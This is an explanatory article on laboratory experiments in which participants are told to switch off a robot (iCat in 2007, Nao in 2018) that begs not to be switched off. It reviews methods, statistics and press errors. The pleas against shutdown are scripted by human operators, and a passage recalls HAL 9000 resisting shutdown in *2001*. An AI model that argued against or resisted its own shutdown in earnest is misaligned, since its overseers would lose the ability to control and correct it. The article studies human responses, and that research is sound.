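# Experiments on switching off robots that object or plead

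## What a switch-off experiment is

A switch-off experiment is a laboratory study of what people do when a robot asks them not to switch it off. A participant spends a few minutes with the robot on a game or a planning task. The experimenter, speaking from another room, then tells the participant to switch the robot off, or mentions that they may. The robot objects, with anything from a request to begging. The participant is alone with it and can reach the switch.

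Researchers have run such experiments since 2007, mostly to find out whether people treat a talking robot as an appliance or more like a companion. The studies are few and small. The first had 38 participants, and one from 2018 had 85.

### From cover story to questionnaire

The participant first hears a cover story, because people who know that someone is timing their reluctance are unlikely to behave naturally. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, told participants that playing a game with the robot would help develop its personality. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, said they were testing a new algorithm to improve how the robot interacts.

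Next, the participant and the robot do a task together. In the 2007 experiment they played Mastermind, a code-breaking game with colours, on the same side for eight minutes, and the robot suggested which colours to try. In the 2018 experiment participants planned a week with the robot by showing it activity cards, then answered its either-or questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The task gives participants time to form an impression of the robot. Experimenters also use the task to vary the robot's behaviour, making it clever or stupid, chatty or strictly businesslike.

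The wording of the instruction that follows the task matters a good deal. In 2007, participants received an order over a walkie-talkie, so leaving the robot on was a small act of disobedience, even if nobody insisted. In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues announced through a loudspeaker that some data needed saving and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot," so participants could leave it on without disobeying anyone. The 2007 participants also knew from their instruction sheet that they would have to switch the robot off at the end, whereas the 2018 participants had only seen the off button in passing, among several other functions.

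The robot objects immediately. The participant then either switches it off, by turning a dial or holding down a button, or leaves it on, and afterwards fills in a questionnaire about the robot and the experience. Some experiments add a silent condition, a comparison group for whom the robot says nothing when it is about to be switched off. Without this group, researchers can't tell whether people hesitate because of what the robot said or because they are slow to switch off any robot they have just played with.

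### The person behind the robot

In both experiments, a person chose what the robot said. In 2007 an experimenter in a second room controlled everything the robot did, following a protocol that specified the right action for each situation. In 2018 the researchers wrote the dialogues in advance, and the experimenter picked the line that fitted what the participant had just said.

Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, define it as a method in which human operators do the technical work of key parts of a system, and participants see the result as if a machine had computed it. The name comes from J. F. Kelley's work around 1980, according to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), though others had run similar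 studies before.

As part of the deception, Horstmann and colleagues told participants that the instructor had to check a data transfer to a powerful computer one floor up and could not hear or see them. They said the cameras in the room were there to check for the robot's mistakes, and they gave each participant a bell to ring after finishing a task.

The equipment a wizard uses to control a robot can affect the conversation. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had five wizards hold 75 short conversations through the same robot head, using three different control desks. With the most restricted desk, the wizard saw video and a transcript and pressed buttons for ready-made sentences. A second desk added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that passed the wizard's own voice, gaze and facial expressions to the robot. Silences were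 longest with the restricted desk, while talk was most closely connected with the headset, and users preferred the robot when the wizard wore the headset. This matters for any experiment that times people's hesitation, because a person who sits through a pause may be torn about switching the robot off, or may just be waiting for a slow operator to make the robot finish its turn.

The wizard was originally a temporary stand-in for whatever part of a system was hardest to build, and developers were supposed to replace the wizard with code, piece by piece. In *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, Thill (2026) makes the more basic complaint that robot research has largely lost this purpose, so researchers can now role-play any scenario, whether or not a robot could fill the role. This complaint applies less to the robot's objection than to the conversation leading up to it, since even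 a cheap toy can play a single pleading sentence at a fixed moment.

### Leaving it on, and taking one's time

The experiments record two outcomes: whether the participant leaves the robot on (does not try to switch it off) and hesitation time (the seconds between a starting signal and switching it off). Studies differ in how they count participants who leave the robot on and in when they start and stop timing hesitation.

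A robot's objection may affect whether people switch it off, how long they take to do it, or both. It could delay everyone and stop no one, or it could persuade a few people to leave the robot on without slowing the rest. A radio report from KAZU (2013), a public station in California, describes a woman facing the robot of the 2007 experiment as it begged. "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" she told it, and then didn't. If the recording stopped there, she would count as having left the robot on, but a longer recording might show that she was only slow.

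The average hesitation time can mislead because it leaves out participants who never switch the robot off. Suppose that five of ten participants always switch it off after 5 seconds, and the other five do so after 30. The average is 17.5 seconds. If a more moving plea persuades the slower five to leave the robot on, the average falls to 5 seconds, even though the plea was more effective. So the average means little unless the number of participants who left the robot on is also reported.

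One reason to time people instead of asking how they felt is that observed behaviour is the more reliable guide, according to Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. People fill in a questionnaire after the event and may adjust their answers to what sounds acceptable. But they also point out that not every state of mind shows in behaviour. Hesitation, for example, can come from either curiosity or pity. Fumbling with an unfamiliar switch also takes time, which is presumably why the 2007 experiment timed the turning of the dial separately.

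### Why the off switch

A well-known film precedent is Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the astronaut Dave Bowman shuts down the ship's computer, HAL 9000, by pulling out its memory modules one after another. HAL argues with him, its speech slows, and at the end it sings "Daisy Bell" at a dragging tempo. The 2007 paper takes its title from that song and opens with the scene and the question of whether Bowman committed murder or carried out necessary maintenance. The experiment also copied HAL's slowing speech by linking the dial to the robot's voice, so the begging slowed as the participant turned the dial towards "off" and sped up again if the participant turned it back.

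*Killing a Robot*, a workshop paper (Bartneck, 2006), proposed that people who take a robot for a machine should have no trouble destroying it if its owner agrees, while people who take it to be alive should hesitate even with the owner's permission. A year later, Bartneck and his colleagues gave the same argument as the reasoning behind their experiment, with "switch off" in place of "destroy". Unlike destruction, switching off can be reversed, but participants in 2007 were told that it would permanently erase the robot's memory and personality.

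On this view, hesitation time measures perceived animacy, or how alive the robot seems to the person judging it. Movement strongly affects this judgment. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that children at first count everything that moves as alive, later only things that move without an outside push, and finally only things that breathe and grow. Adults see life in geometrical shapes on a screen if the shapes seem to chase a goal or avoid an obstacle. Researchers can also ask participants about animacy directly. The 2009 paper by Bartneck and colleagues provides word pairs for this, such as dead/alive, mechanical/organic and inert/interactive, and participants mark a position between the two words. These pairs form one of the widely used Godspeed questionnaires.

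However, hesitating to switch off a robot doesn't reliably show that a person thinks it is alive. Even if that belief always makes people hesitate, they may also hesitate because they want to hear what the robot will say next or suspect that the experimenter is testing them.

Anthropomorphism, which the 2009 paper defines as attributing human form, characteristics or behaviour to things that are not human, is related to seeming alive but distinct from it. A worm, for example, is alive but not at all like a person. The questionnaires for the two ideas still share an item (artificial/lifelike). *A scoping review of HRI research on anthropomorphism* finds conceptual problems in how the field of human-robot interaction (HRI) handles the term, and these problems carry over into the field's methods.

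Horstmann and colleagues started from a different theory, the media equation, which holds that people apply the social rules of human company to computers and other media. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set it out in a 1996 book of that name and gave an evolutionary explanation. For thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain learned to respond to such behaviour socially and has had no time to learn an exception for machines. The theory does not require people to believe that the machine has feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains that Nass and his colleagues distinguished these automatic reactions from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief. According to *The persuasive power of robot touch*, people who show these reactions will even deny having them, because they consider such reactions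 inappropriate.

The classic evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer tutored people and praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on the study's index, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups at 5.7. One possible reason is that people now assume all computers are connected, so they may have been polite in both rooms. Heyselaar instead suggests that the effect occurs only with technology that is still new to its users. In line with this, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer treat computers socially, while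 people between 43 and 51 still do.

Participants in both the 2007 and the 2018 experiments were on average in their early or middle twenties. Most were used to desktop computers, but humanoid robots were still new to them. If the effect depends on novelty, it makes sense to look for it with robots, even in an age group that might be expected to show little of it.

The off switch appealed to Horstmann and colleagues because it makes an awkward test of the media equation. Earlier studies had used situations that people know from dealing with one another, such as giving feedback. Switching off is routine with a device but has no equivalent between people, short of killing someone or putting them to sleep, so habit and social instinct conflict. The drawback is that a switch-off experiment cannot include a comparison group dealing with a human being, which critics say media equation studies often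 lack.

### iCat and Nao

The robot in the 2007 experiment was iCat, a desktop research robot from Philips, 38 centimetres tall, with the face of a cat. It could not move from its place. Philips' *iCat, the arrival of a 'smart roommate'* explains that an earlier model, Lino, had driven around the room, but the engineers learned that dialogue mattered much more to users than movement, so they concentrated on the face instead. Thirteen motors move iCat's head, eyes, eyelids, eyebrows and mouth so that it can look happy, angry or sad, and coloured lights in its ears show whether it is listening or asleep. Philips chose a cat based on a survey in which users compared sketches. Meerbeek, Hoonhout and colleagues, who worked on the robot at Philips Research, found that both children and adults could tell differently programmed personalities apart, which made iCat suitable for an experiment comparing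 a friendly and an unfriendly version.

Horstmann and colleagues used Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran-Robotics. *The NAO humanoid* (Gouaillier, Hugel and colleagues, 2008), written by its makers, describes a robot 57 centimetres tall and weighing about 4.5 kilograms, with a shell designed to look friendly and 25 degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which its joints can turn. The makers planned to sell it to laboratories for about 10,000 euros, when Fujitsu's comparable HOAP cost about 50,000 dollars. Nao became the closest the field has to a standard robot. *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Weiss and Bartneck, 2015) counted 35 different robots in 69 studies. Nao appeared in 18 of those studies and was the only robot that several research groups used often.

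Nao can walk and gesture but has no motors to move its face, so it can plead only with its voice and body. An iCat can look sad while it begs.

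## The 2007 experiment: a begging robot that was clever or stupid, friendly or unfriendly

Bartneck and colleagues tested whether intelligence and agreeableness make a robot seem alive. They based their case for intelligence on how people treat other living things. People worry little about the rights of bacteria, but laws protect animals, and people treat dogs and cats better than ants. Agreeable people care about getting along with others and are considerate, helpful and willing to compromise. The researchers thought this trait might matter most when a person and a robot work together. If both qualities make a robot seem more alive, people should take longest to switch off a clever, friendly iCat.

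### Four versions of one robot

Each participant met one of four versions of the iCat robot: clever and friendly, clever and unfriendly, stupid and friendly, or stupid and unfriendly. They played Mastermind together, a game in which players work out a hidden row of coloured pins. After each guess, players learn how many pins are the right colour in the right place and how many are the right colour in the wrong place. When iCat suggested a colour, its ears lit up in that colour.

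The suggestions came from a Mastermind-solving program with three levels of skill. The researchers used the highest level for the clever robot and the lowest for the stupid one. At both levels the program took the participant's last move into account, so that the robot seemed to be thinking along with its partner. Participants later rated how intelligent the robot's choices were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the clever robot 5.4 on average and the stupid one between 2.5 and 2.9.

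The robot's friendliness depended on its wording. Bartneck gave KAZU two examples: the agreeable robot asked, "Oh, could I possibly make a suggestion now?", and the disagreeable one said, "It's my turn now. Do this!" The researchers report no check that participants found one friendlier than the other. Their questionnaire included a scale from unfriendly to friendly, but only as filler to disguise the questions about intelligence. These lines are hard to confuse, so the manipulation probably worked, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the intelligence manipulation.

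### The warning, the order and the dial

Before the game, participants read on the instruction sheet that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After they had a chance to ask questions, the experimenter took them to the room, seated them at a laptop and left. They played for eight minutes, knowing that the session would end with switching iCat off.

Some retellings misplace the warning that switching the robot off would erase its personality. In IEEE Spectrum's *Good News*, it comes over the intercom with the order to switch off, and KAZU also places it at the end of the game. The participants had known for at least eight minutes when they got the order. If they had only just found out, their hesitation time would have included the moment they needed to take it in.

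When the experimenter's instruction came over the walkie-talkie, iCat immediately started begging, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The robot sat to the participant's right, and the dial was on the left. The dial turned through 300 degrees between "on" and "off" and also set the speed of the robot's speech. At "off", the robot fell silent and moved into a switched-off pose. Hesitation time was the time from the instruction until the dial was fully at "off".

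It therefore included any conversation in between. Bartneck told KAZU that people "started to have dialogues with the robot", apologising and explaining that they had to switch it off, but then still not doing it.

### How long people waited

Forty-nine people took part, 33 men and 16 women aged 18 to 59. Most had some connection with Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, none had interacted with an iCat before, and each received five euros. The researchers dropped eleven participants from the analysis. A programming error had given the first seven the same Mastermind puzzle several times, so they remembered the solution and the game became too easy. Four more sessions had gone wrong in other ways. One participant, for example, had switched the robot off before being told to.

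The remaining 38 all switched the robot off. The table gives their average hesitation times in seconds, along with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times varied around each average.

| Robot | Participants | Mean hesitation time | Standard deviation | Mean time turning the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever, friendly | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 | 0.9 |
| Clever, unfriendly | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
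| Stupid, friendly | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Stupid, unfriendly | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

People took between one and two seconds on average to turn the dial, so nearly all of the delay came before they turned it. Neither trouble with an unfamiliar switch nor the effect borrowed from HAL, in which the robot's voice slowed to a stop as the dial turned, can explain the differences between the groups. The slowing voice gave people little time to change their minds, and the group that waited longest turned the dial fastest.

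Bartneck and colleagues tested the differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between group averages with the variation within groups. Cleverness and friendliness both had statistically significant effects (p < 0.05), meaning that gaps this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the quality made no difference. Participants took an average of 24.9 seconds to switch off a clever robot and 14.8 seconds to switch off a stupid one (F(1,34) = 4.21, p = 0.048). They took an average of 26.1 seconds for a friendly robot and 13.5 seconds for an unfriendly one, if the clever and stupid robots are weighted equally (F(1,34) = 6.52, p = 0.015).

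In the table, cleverness added about 17 seconds when the robot was friendly and only three or four when it was unfriendly. That difference could easily be chance. A test for an interaction, meaning whether the effect of one quality depends on the other, found nothing significant. The paper omits the test's figures, but the published averages and standard deviations give an F of about 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.18.

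The researchers ask readers to treat the results "with great care" because the groups were so small. The average of 34.5 seconds comes from eight people and has a margin of error of about 19 seconds in either direction. If one of the eight had hesitated for a minute longer, the average would have risen by 7.5 seconds. The test also assumes that times vary about equally in every group, which they clearly did not. A version of the test without that assumption, calculated from the same published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for agreeableness but about 0.07 for intelligence. The evidence for an effect of agreeableness is therefore stronger, even though the paper puts intelligence first.

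In the questionnaire, participants reported enjoying play with the stupid robot more than with the clever one (5.2 to 5.5 points out of 7, against 4.1 to 4.6). This difference was also significant, but the paper doesn't discuss it. Perhaps a partner that solves the puzzle leaves less for the human to do. People were slower to switch off the clever robot even though they had enjoyed it less, so the effect of intelligence can't simply be that people hesitate to switch off a robot they have had fun with.

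### "Three times as long"

The paper's abstract reports that people hesitated three times as long to switch off an agreeable and intelligent robot as a disagreeable and unintelligent one, and most later accounts repeat this result. The ratio is correct after rounding (34.5 is 2.9 times 11.8), but it compares the two extreme groups, whose robots differed in both agreeableness and intelligence.

Changing only one quality had a smaller effect, well short of tripling the time people hesitated. They hesitated 1.9 times as long over the clever robot as over the stupid one when both were friendly, and 1.3 times as long when both were unfriendly. They hesitated 2.3 times as long over the friendly robot as over the unfriendly one when both were clever, and 1.5 times as long when both were stupid.

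Even researchers have blurred this distinction. Horstmann and colleagues write in their introduction that participants hesitated three times longer when the robot had made "agreeable or intelligent suggestions". The "or" implies that either quality alone had the effect that the two had together. They correctly use "and" a few pages later.

### The scientist who was not in the room

Press reports have also misdescribed how the robot was switched off. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, all the participants in 2007 "were forced to turn the machine off by an observing scientist". The Verge had made the same claim earlier that month in *New study finds it’s harder to turn off a robot* (2018).

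The participants were alone with the robot, while its operator followed events from a second room. The experimenter gave the order to switch it off once, over the walkie-talkie. According to the paper, participants "were not forced or further encouraged to switch the robot off", so they were free to do as the robot asked and leave it on.

The mistake may come from other experiments by the same researcher. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a version of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments with a robot in the victim's place. Milgram had ordered people to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a man who begged them to stop, while an experimenter urged them on. In the robot version, the experimenter did stay in the room, and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, up to three times. Horstmann and colleagues discuss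 that experiment and the iCat one in the same paragraph, then conclude that people have fewer scruples about mistreating robots than humans, at least under "a persistent authoritarian instructor". A journalist working from their paper could easily have taken the description to cover both experiments.

All 38 participants switched the robot off even though no scientist was standing over them, although participants in some later experiments did leave the robot on. The 38 may still not have felt free to refuse, since they had accepted money to take part and then received a direct order.

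### Did the robot seem alive?

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people perceive intelligent robots as more alive, and that agreeableness adds to the effect. They inferred this from the hesitation times, using the social rule of reciprocity ("one hand washes the other"), and did not ask participants how alive the robot seemed.

Clifford Nass, one of the two originators of the media equation, had tested this rule on computers in 1996. According to KAZU, people spent about twenty minutes asking questions of a computer that was either very helpful or useless. They were then asked on screen to do a tedious colour-matching task to help a computer improve. People did far more of it for the computer that had just helped them than for another one across the aisle. If their computer had been useless, they did more for the other one.

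Bartneck and colleagues argue that people likewise hesitated to switch off a robot that had helped them win. Sparing the robot repays its help only if being switched off is bad for it, which is possible only if it is to some degree alive. By this reasoning, participants who hesitated longer must have seen the robot as more alive.

The last step is weak. Nass's computers had no face and no voice, and people still repaid them by doing a boring chore. They probably didn't think a desktop computer was alive, or that colour-matching did it any good. If people return favours to a machine like that, they can return one to iCat without thinking it alive either. Reciprocity also doesn't easily explain the effect of friendliness, because the polite robot's advice was no better than the rude one's. The best support for it is that participants found the game easier with the polite robot, so they may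 have felt better helped.

The researchers considered a rival explanation. A clever robot may look more expensive, and people are more careful with a Fabergé egg than with a chocolate one. They replied that this assumes participants saw the robot as a dead object, since anyone asked to kill a horse would think about taking a life before thinking about the price. That reply takes for granted what the experiment was meant to find out. But they also proposed a fair test, which was to repeat the experiment with a separate measure of animacy. If that measure were unrelated to what people did, explanations such as cost would be worth considering.

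Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment in Japan, as reported in *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* They had 62 students in Kyoto play Mastermind with either iCat or Robovie II, a 114-centimetre-tall robot with arms. The warning, the begging and the dial were the same as before, but an alarm clock now signalled when to switch the robot off. Afterwards the students rated the robot's animacy on six word pairs. Those who found their robot more intelligent also tended to find it more alive (correlation 0.56). Hesitation time did not correlate significantly with either rating.

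By the researchers' own standard, this counts against treating hesitation as evidence of perceived animacy, though it doesn't quite refute the idea. With 62 people, a correlation of about 0.25 or more would have been significant, so the experiment would have detected a strong link but could have missed a weak one. Both robots also gave good advice throughout, so the Kyoto experiment could not repeat the contrast between clever and stupid. Still, it tested the inference directly and found no support for it. The 2009 paper doesn't discuss this consequence. It cites the earlier hesitation times as a sign that a robot's behaviour matters more than its body for how alive it seems. In 2018, Bartneck was still telling Popular Science that people hesitate because they "perceive robots to be somewhat alive".

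His group had been more cautious about a companion experiment presented at the same conference in 2007. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) gave 25 students a hammer and told them to kill a small crawling robot. The students hit the stupid version about three times as often as the clever one. But a student might strike one hard blow as a mercy killing, or tap lightly many times to limit the damage, so the researchers decided it was safer to draw conclusions only about intelligence and behaviour.

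People's explanations show that one hesitation can have several causes, some of them mundane. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), Riddoch and Cross told people in Glasgow to hit a humanoid robot called Pepper, stopped them as they stood up to do it, and asked what had been going through their minds. Of the 65 people they interviewed, 30 had needed time to process the instruction, 25 were worried about the cost, and 18 were taken aback by the mallet, which was heavy and real. About half described Pepper as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Not all of this applies to iCat, since turning a dial breaks nothing and the participants knew that the order was coming.

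The cover story of the 2007 experiment may also explain the hesitation, though the paper does not discuss this. Participants believed that they were helping to develop the robot's personality, and after eight minutes they had to erase it. Erasing a clever, charming robot would seem a waste of successful work, or even a mistake, while little would be lost by erasing a rude one that was bad at Mastermind. Participants would then hesitate longer over the clever, friendly robot than over the stupid, unfriendly one, even if none of them thought that it was alive.

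### Every robot begged

The experiment's most important limit is that all 38 participants heard the robot beg. Without a silent iCat for comparison, the study cannot show how begging affects hesitation. Even the shortest average, 11.8 seconds for the stupid and unfriendly robot, includes the few seconds people need to put down the game, register the order and find the dial. The study cannot separate the time people would have taken anyway from any time the begging added.

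The significant results compare four groups that differed in what had happened during the game. They do not show how the game and the begging worked together. Eight minutes with a clever, polite partner may make people slow to switch it off whether or not it begs, or the good impression may matter only because it makes the begging harder to ignore. The paper does not specify whether the rude robot begged in the same words as the polite one, so the wording could also have played a part. If the polite robot pleaded more politely, some of the effect of agreeableness may be due to the plea.

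The experiment supports one narrow conclusion about the begging, which is that it persuaded none of these 38 people to leave the robot on. Other people might still refuse to switch it off under the same conditions. If 7% of people would refuse, a group of 38 would still contain no refusals about one time in sixteen.

Horstmann and colleagues point out that the 2007 study did not examine how the robot's objection influenced participants. In their own experiment, about half of the participants heard the robot object to being switched off, and the rest did not.

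## The 2018 experiment: a robot that objected or stayed silent

Horstmann and colleagues, from the University of Duisburg-Essen and RWTH Aachen University in Germany, studied how a robot's manner during tasks and its objection at the end affect people's willingness to switch it off. With some participants, Nao joked and talked about itself (the "social interaction"). With others, it dealt only with the task (the "functional interaction"). At the end, Nao either objected to being switched off or said nothing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four resulting groups.

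The researchers recruited 89 people and dropped four because of technical problems. The remaining 85 were 56 women and 29 men with an average age of just under 23. All but three were students, most of them in technical subjects. Each group had 21 or 22 people, about twice as many as the groups in 2007.

### Ten minutes with Nao

After hearing the cover story, participants filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to robots and technology. The instructor then introduced Nao, pointed out the on/off button and left the room. Pressing the button briefly made the robot give a short status report, and holding it down switched the robot off. A few participants had encountered a Nao before, but none had switched one off.

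For the weekly schedule, participants had seven activity cards, including swimming, a concert, a party and work. They picked one for each day and explained the choice to Nao. They then rated the robot on a computer and moved on to the question game, in which Nao asked sixteen either-or questions. Each task took about five minutes.

In the experiment, "social" and "functional" described the robot's manner, which stayed the same through both tasks, so each participant met either a chatty Nao or a businesslike one. An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018) instead applies the words to the tasks, calling the question game social and the schedule functional.

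### Two scripts for the same conversation

The researchers wrote parallel social and functional scripts, so that Nao could respond to the same answer in either style. When a participant preferred pizza to pasta, the social robot agreed and added, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." The functional robot replied, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

The social script drew on research into how people become close. Nao told participants about its likes and dislikes, made jokes and referred back to earlier parts of the conversation. When they reached Saturday in the schedule, it said that day was its birthday and it hoped for many presents, then asked about their plans. The functional robot asked only which activity they had chosen for Saturday and reminded them that the remaining activity would fall on Sunday. Before the break between the tasks, the social robot said it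 was looking forward to continuing, while the functional robot said another task would follow the questionnaires.

The functional robot was still polite, and it spoke and gestured like the social one. The experiment therefore compares a warm humanoid with a dry one, and cannot show how people would treat a machine with no social behaviour. The researchers also changed humour, self-disclosure and the other social features together, so any effect of the social script could come from one of them or from the combination. Participants found the social robot more likeable, so they did notice the difference.

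### The offer and the objection

After the second task, the instructor announced over the loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and told participants they could switch Nao off. They had not expected this choice, so they could not have decided during the game.

At this point Nao either said nothing or cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not get bright again. The researchers report the same wording for the social and functional robots, so the plea itself can't explain differences between the two, as it might have in the 2007 study.

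Horstmann and colleagues also gave no warning like the one about iCat's memory. The only suggestion that anything bad might happen to Nao came from Nao itself, and only in the groups that heard it object.

The instructor returned after a couple of minutes with the final questionnaires. The experiment counted participants as leaving the robot on if they had not tried to switch it off by then, even if they were still undecided.

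### Thirteen people and one person

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard Nao object left it on, compared with one of the 42 in the silent condition. If the objection had made no difference, about seven people in each group would have left the robot on. The researchers tested the counts with a loglinear analysis, a method for finding links between several either-or variables, and found the difference too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001).

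The silent condition also makes several mundane explanations less likely. Participants might have left the robot on because they were lazy, unfamiliar with the button, or afraid of disturbing the data while it was being saved. These reasons applied equally when Nao was silent, and 41 of 42 people still tried to switch it off. They may still have contributed to a few decisions.

The robot's manner, social or functional, made no significant difference to whether people left it on (p = 0.24). The researchers give numbers only for the objection and silence totals and show the four groups in a chart. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* reports from the chart that about a quarter of the 21 people who heard the social robot object left it on, as did more than a third of the 22 who heard the functional one. In total, 13 people in these two groups left the robot on, so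 the numbers must be 5 and 8. When the robot stayed silent, all 21 people with the social robot tried to switch it off, as did 20 of the 21 with the functional one. Running the researchers' tests on these four counts reproduces their published results.

The Register concluded that friendliness was a disadvantage for a robot objecting to being switched off, but the numbers are too small to support that. If two of the eight people who spared the functional robot had switched it off instead, the proportions sparing each robot would have been almost the same, 6 of 22 for the functional robot and 5 of 21 for the social one. The researchers had expected the objection to work best after a social interaction, and the counts don't support that either (p = 0.46 for the combination of manner and objection).

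The objection had an effect after both kinds of interaction. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of just under 0.05 for 5 of 21 against none of 21, and about 0.02 for 8 of 22 against 1 of 21. Neither comparison is strong evidence alone, but both differences are in the same direction.

### Timing the first push

The researchers used video recordings to measure hesitation time for the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off. This was the time from the end of the instructor's announcement, or from the end of Nao's objection if it objected, to the first push of the button. Some people pushed the robot's hand or head instead, and the researchers counted that as well.

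Stopping the clock at the first push was sensible, because many participants had trouble with the button. Only 36 managed with one attempt, while 27 needed two or three and eight needed four to seven. Perhaps some had forgotten to hold the button down, since a short press only produced a status report. Eleven people needed help from the experimenter, who offered it only when someone was obviously trying to switch the robot off. This may have revealed that the instructor could see into the room after all, but by then the participant had decided and the clock had stopped.

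Timing began only after Nao finished objecting, so the comparison between objection and silence is conservative. People who heard the objection could take in the offer and look for the button before their time began to count. Their hesitation would have been a few seconds longer if measured from the instructor's last word. These times are not comparable with those from 2007, which included everything iCat said after the order.

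Horstmann and colleagues excluded 16 people from the timing analysis: 14 who never tried to switch the robot off, one who had not understood the announcement, and one who had completely forgotten how to switch the robot off. That leaves 69 people. The paper doesn't list the size of each group, but only the numbers in this table fit all of its averages and test results.

| Robot | Participants | Left it on | Timed | Mean hesitation time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
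|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, objecting | 21 | 5 | 16 | 6.19 | 4.61 |
| Social, silent | 21 | 0 | 21 | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Functional, objecting | 22 | 8 | 14 | 14.36 | 15.39 |
| Functional, silent | 21 | 1 | 18 | 4.28 | 2.49 |

The two silent groups provide an estimate, missing from the 2007 experiment, of how long people take to switch off a robot that doesn't object. Both groups took between four and five seconds, which is about the time needed to understand the offer, lean over and find the button. These figures show little sign that people were reluctant to switch off a robot merely because they had just spent ten minutes with it. The social robot's jokes and confidences made no measurable difference either, since the times for the silent social and functional robots differed by less than a second (p = 0.75).

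### A doubling that came from one group

People took an average of 10.0 seconds to switch off an objecting robot and 4.7 seconds to switch off a silent one (F(1,65) = 9.59, p = 0.003). Popular Science correctly reported that those who switched off the objecting robot "took twice as long on average", but this average combines two groups with very different results. The objection made people take 3.4 times as long after a functional interaction with the robot and 1.2 times as long after a social one.

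When the robot objected, people waited an average of 10.1 seconds longer to switch it off after the functional interaction and 1.1 seconds longer after the social one, so about nine-tenths of the effect came from the functional group. The 1.1-second difference could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.4, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). The researchers write that the objection made people wait significantly longer only after a functional interaction.

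People who heard the robot object may have paused to find out whether it had finished speaking, not because they were reluctant to switch it off. People in the silent condition had no such reason to wait. But if this pause were long, it should also have appeared after the social interaction, where the same words added only about a second. Waiting for the robot to finish therefore can't explain the ten seconds added after the functional interaction, unless people were more inclined to wait for the functional robot to say something else.

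After the social interaction, the objection persuaded about a quarter of the participants to leave the robot on and hardly slowed the rest. Measuring only hesitation time would have shown almost no effect in this group. After the functional interaction, the objection affected both whether participants left the robot on and how long they hesitated.

A few very long times may have raised the functional group's average, however. The group had only 14 people, and the standard deviation of their times was larger than the mean. Since nobody can hesitate for less than zero seconds, this usually means that most times were short and a few were very long. The 14 people waited about 201 seconds in total, so if one of them had waited a full minute, the other 13 would have averaged less than 11 seconds. The researchers report no medians, which would have shown how long a typical member of the group took.

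The analysis of variance also assumes a similar spread in every group, as it did in 2007, and here the largest standard deviation is seven times the smallest. A version of the test without that assumption, calculated from the published figures, gives these p-values:

| Effect on hesitation time | Published p-value | Allowing for unequal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Objection or silence | 0.003 | 0.02 |
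| Social or functional interaction | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| Objection working differently after the two interactions | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The evidence that people take longer to switch off a robot that objects still holds after the correction. The evidence that an objection delays them more after a functional interaction is now borderline, and the two interactions no longer differ significantly overall. The researchers suggested that the sudden emotion clashed with participants' earlier impression of a businesslike machine, but the difference this would explain is uncertain.

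However, the averages understate how much the objection deterred people, because they leave out those who never tried to switch the robot off (8 of 22 in one group and 5 of 21 in the other).

### What the researchers had predicted

Horstmann and colleagues reasoned from the media equation that a sociable robot would seem more like a living being, and that its objection would strengthen this impression. They therefore expected the sociable robot to have the advantage on both outcomes, most of all when it objected.

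| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An objection makes people more likely to leave the robot on | Held |
| An objection makes people take longer to switch it off | Held, but almost entirely in the functional group |
| A social interaction makes people more likely to leave the robot on | Failed |
| A social interaction makes people take longer | Failed, with longer times after the functional interaction |
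| People are especially likely to leave the robot on after a social interaction and an objection | Failed |
| People take especially long after a social interaction and an objection | Failed, with the longest times after a functional interaction and an objection |
| A social interaction makes the robot more likeable, and people therefore hesitate longer | Failed |
| A social interaction makes the robot more likeable, and people therefore feel more stress afterwards | Held |
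| Negative attitudes towards robots and enthusiasm for technology change the effect of the interaction on hesitation time | Held for both |
| Negative attitudes towards robots and enthusiasm for technology change the effect of the objection on hesitation time | Held for negative attitudes, not significant for enthusiasm |

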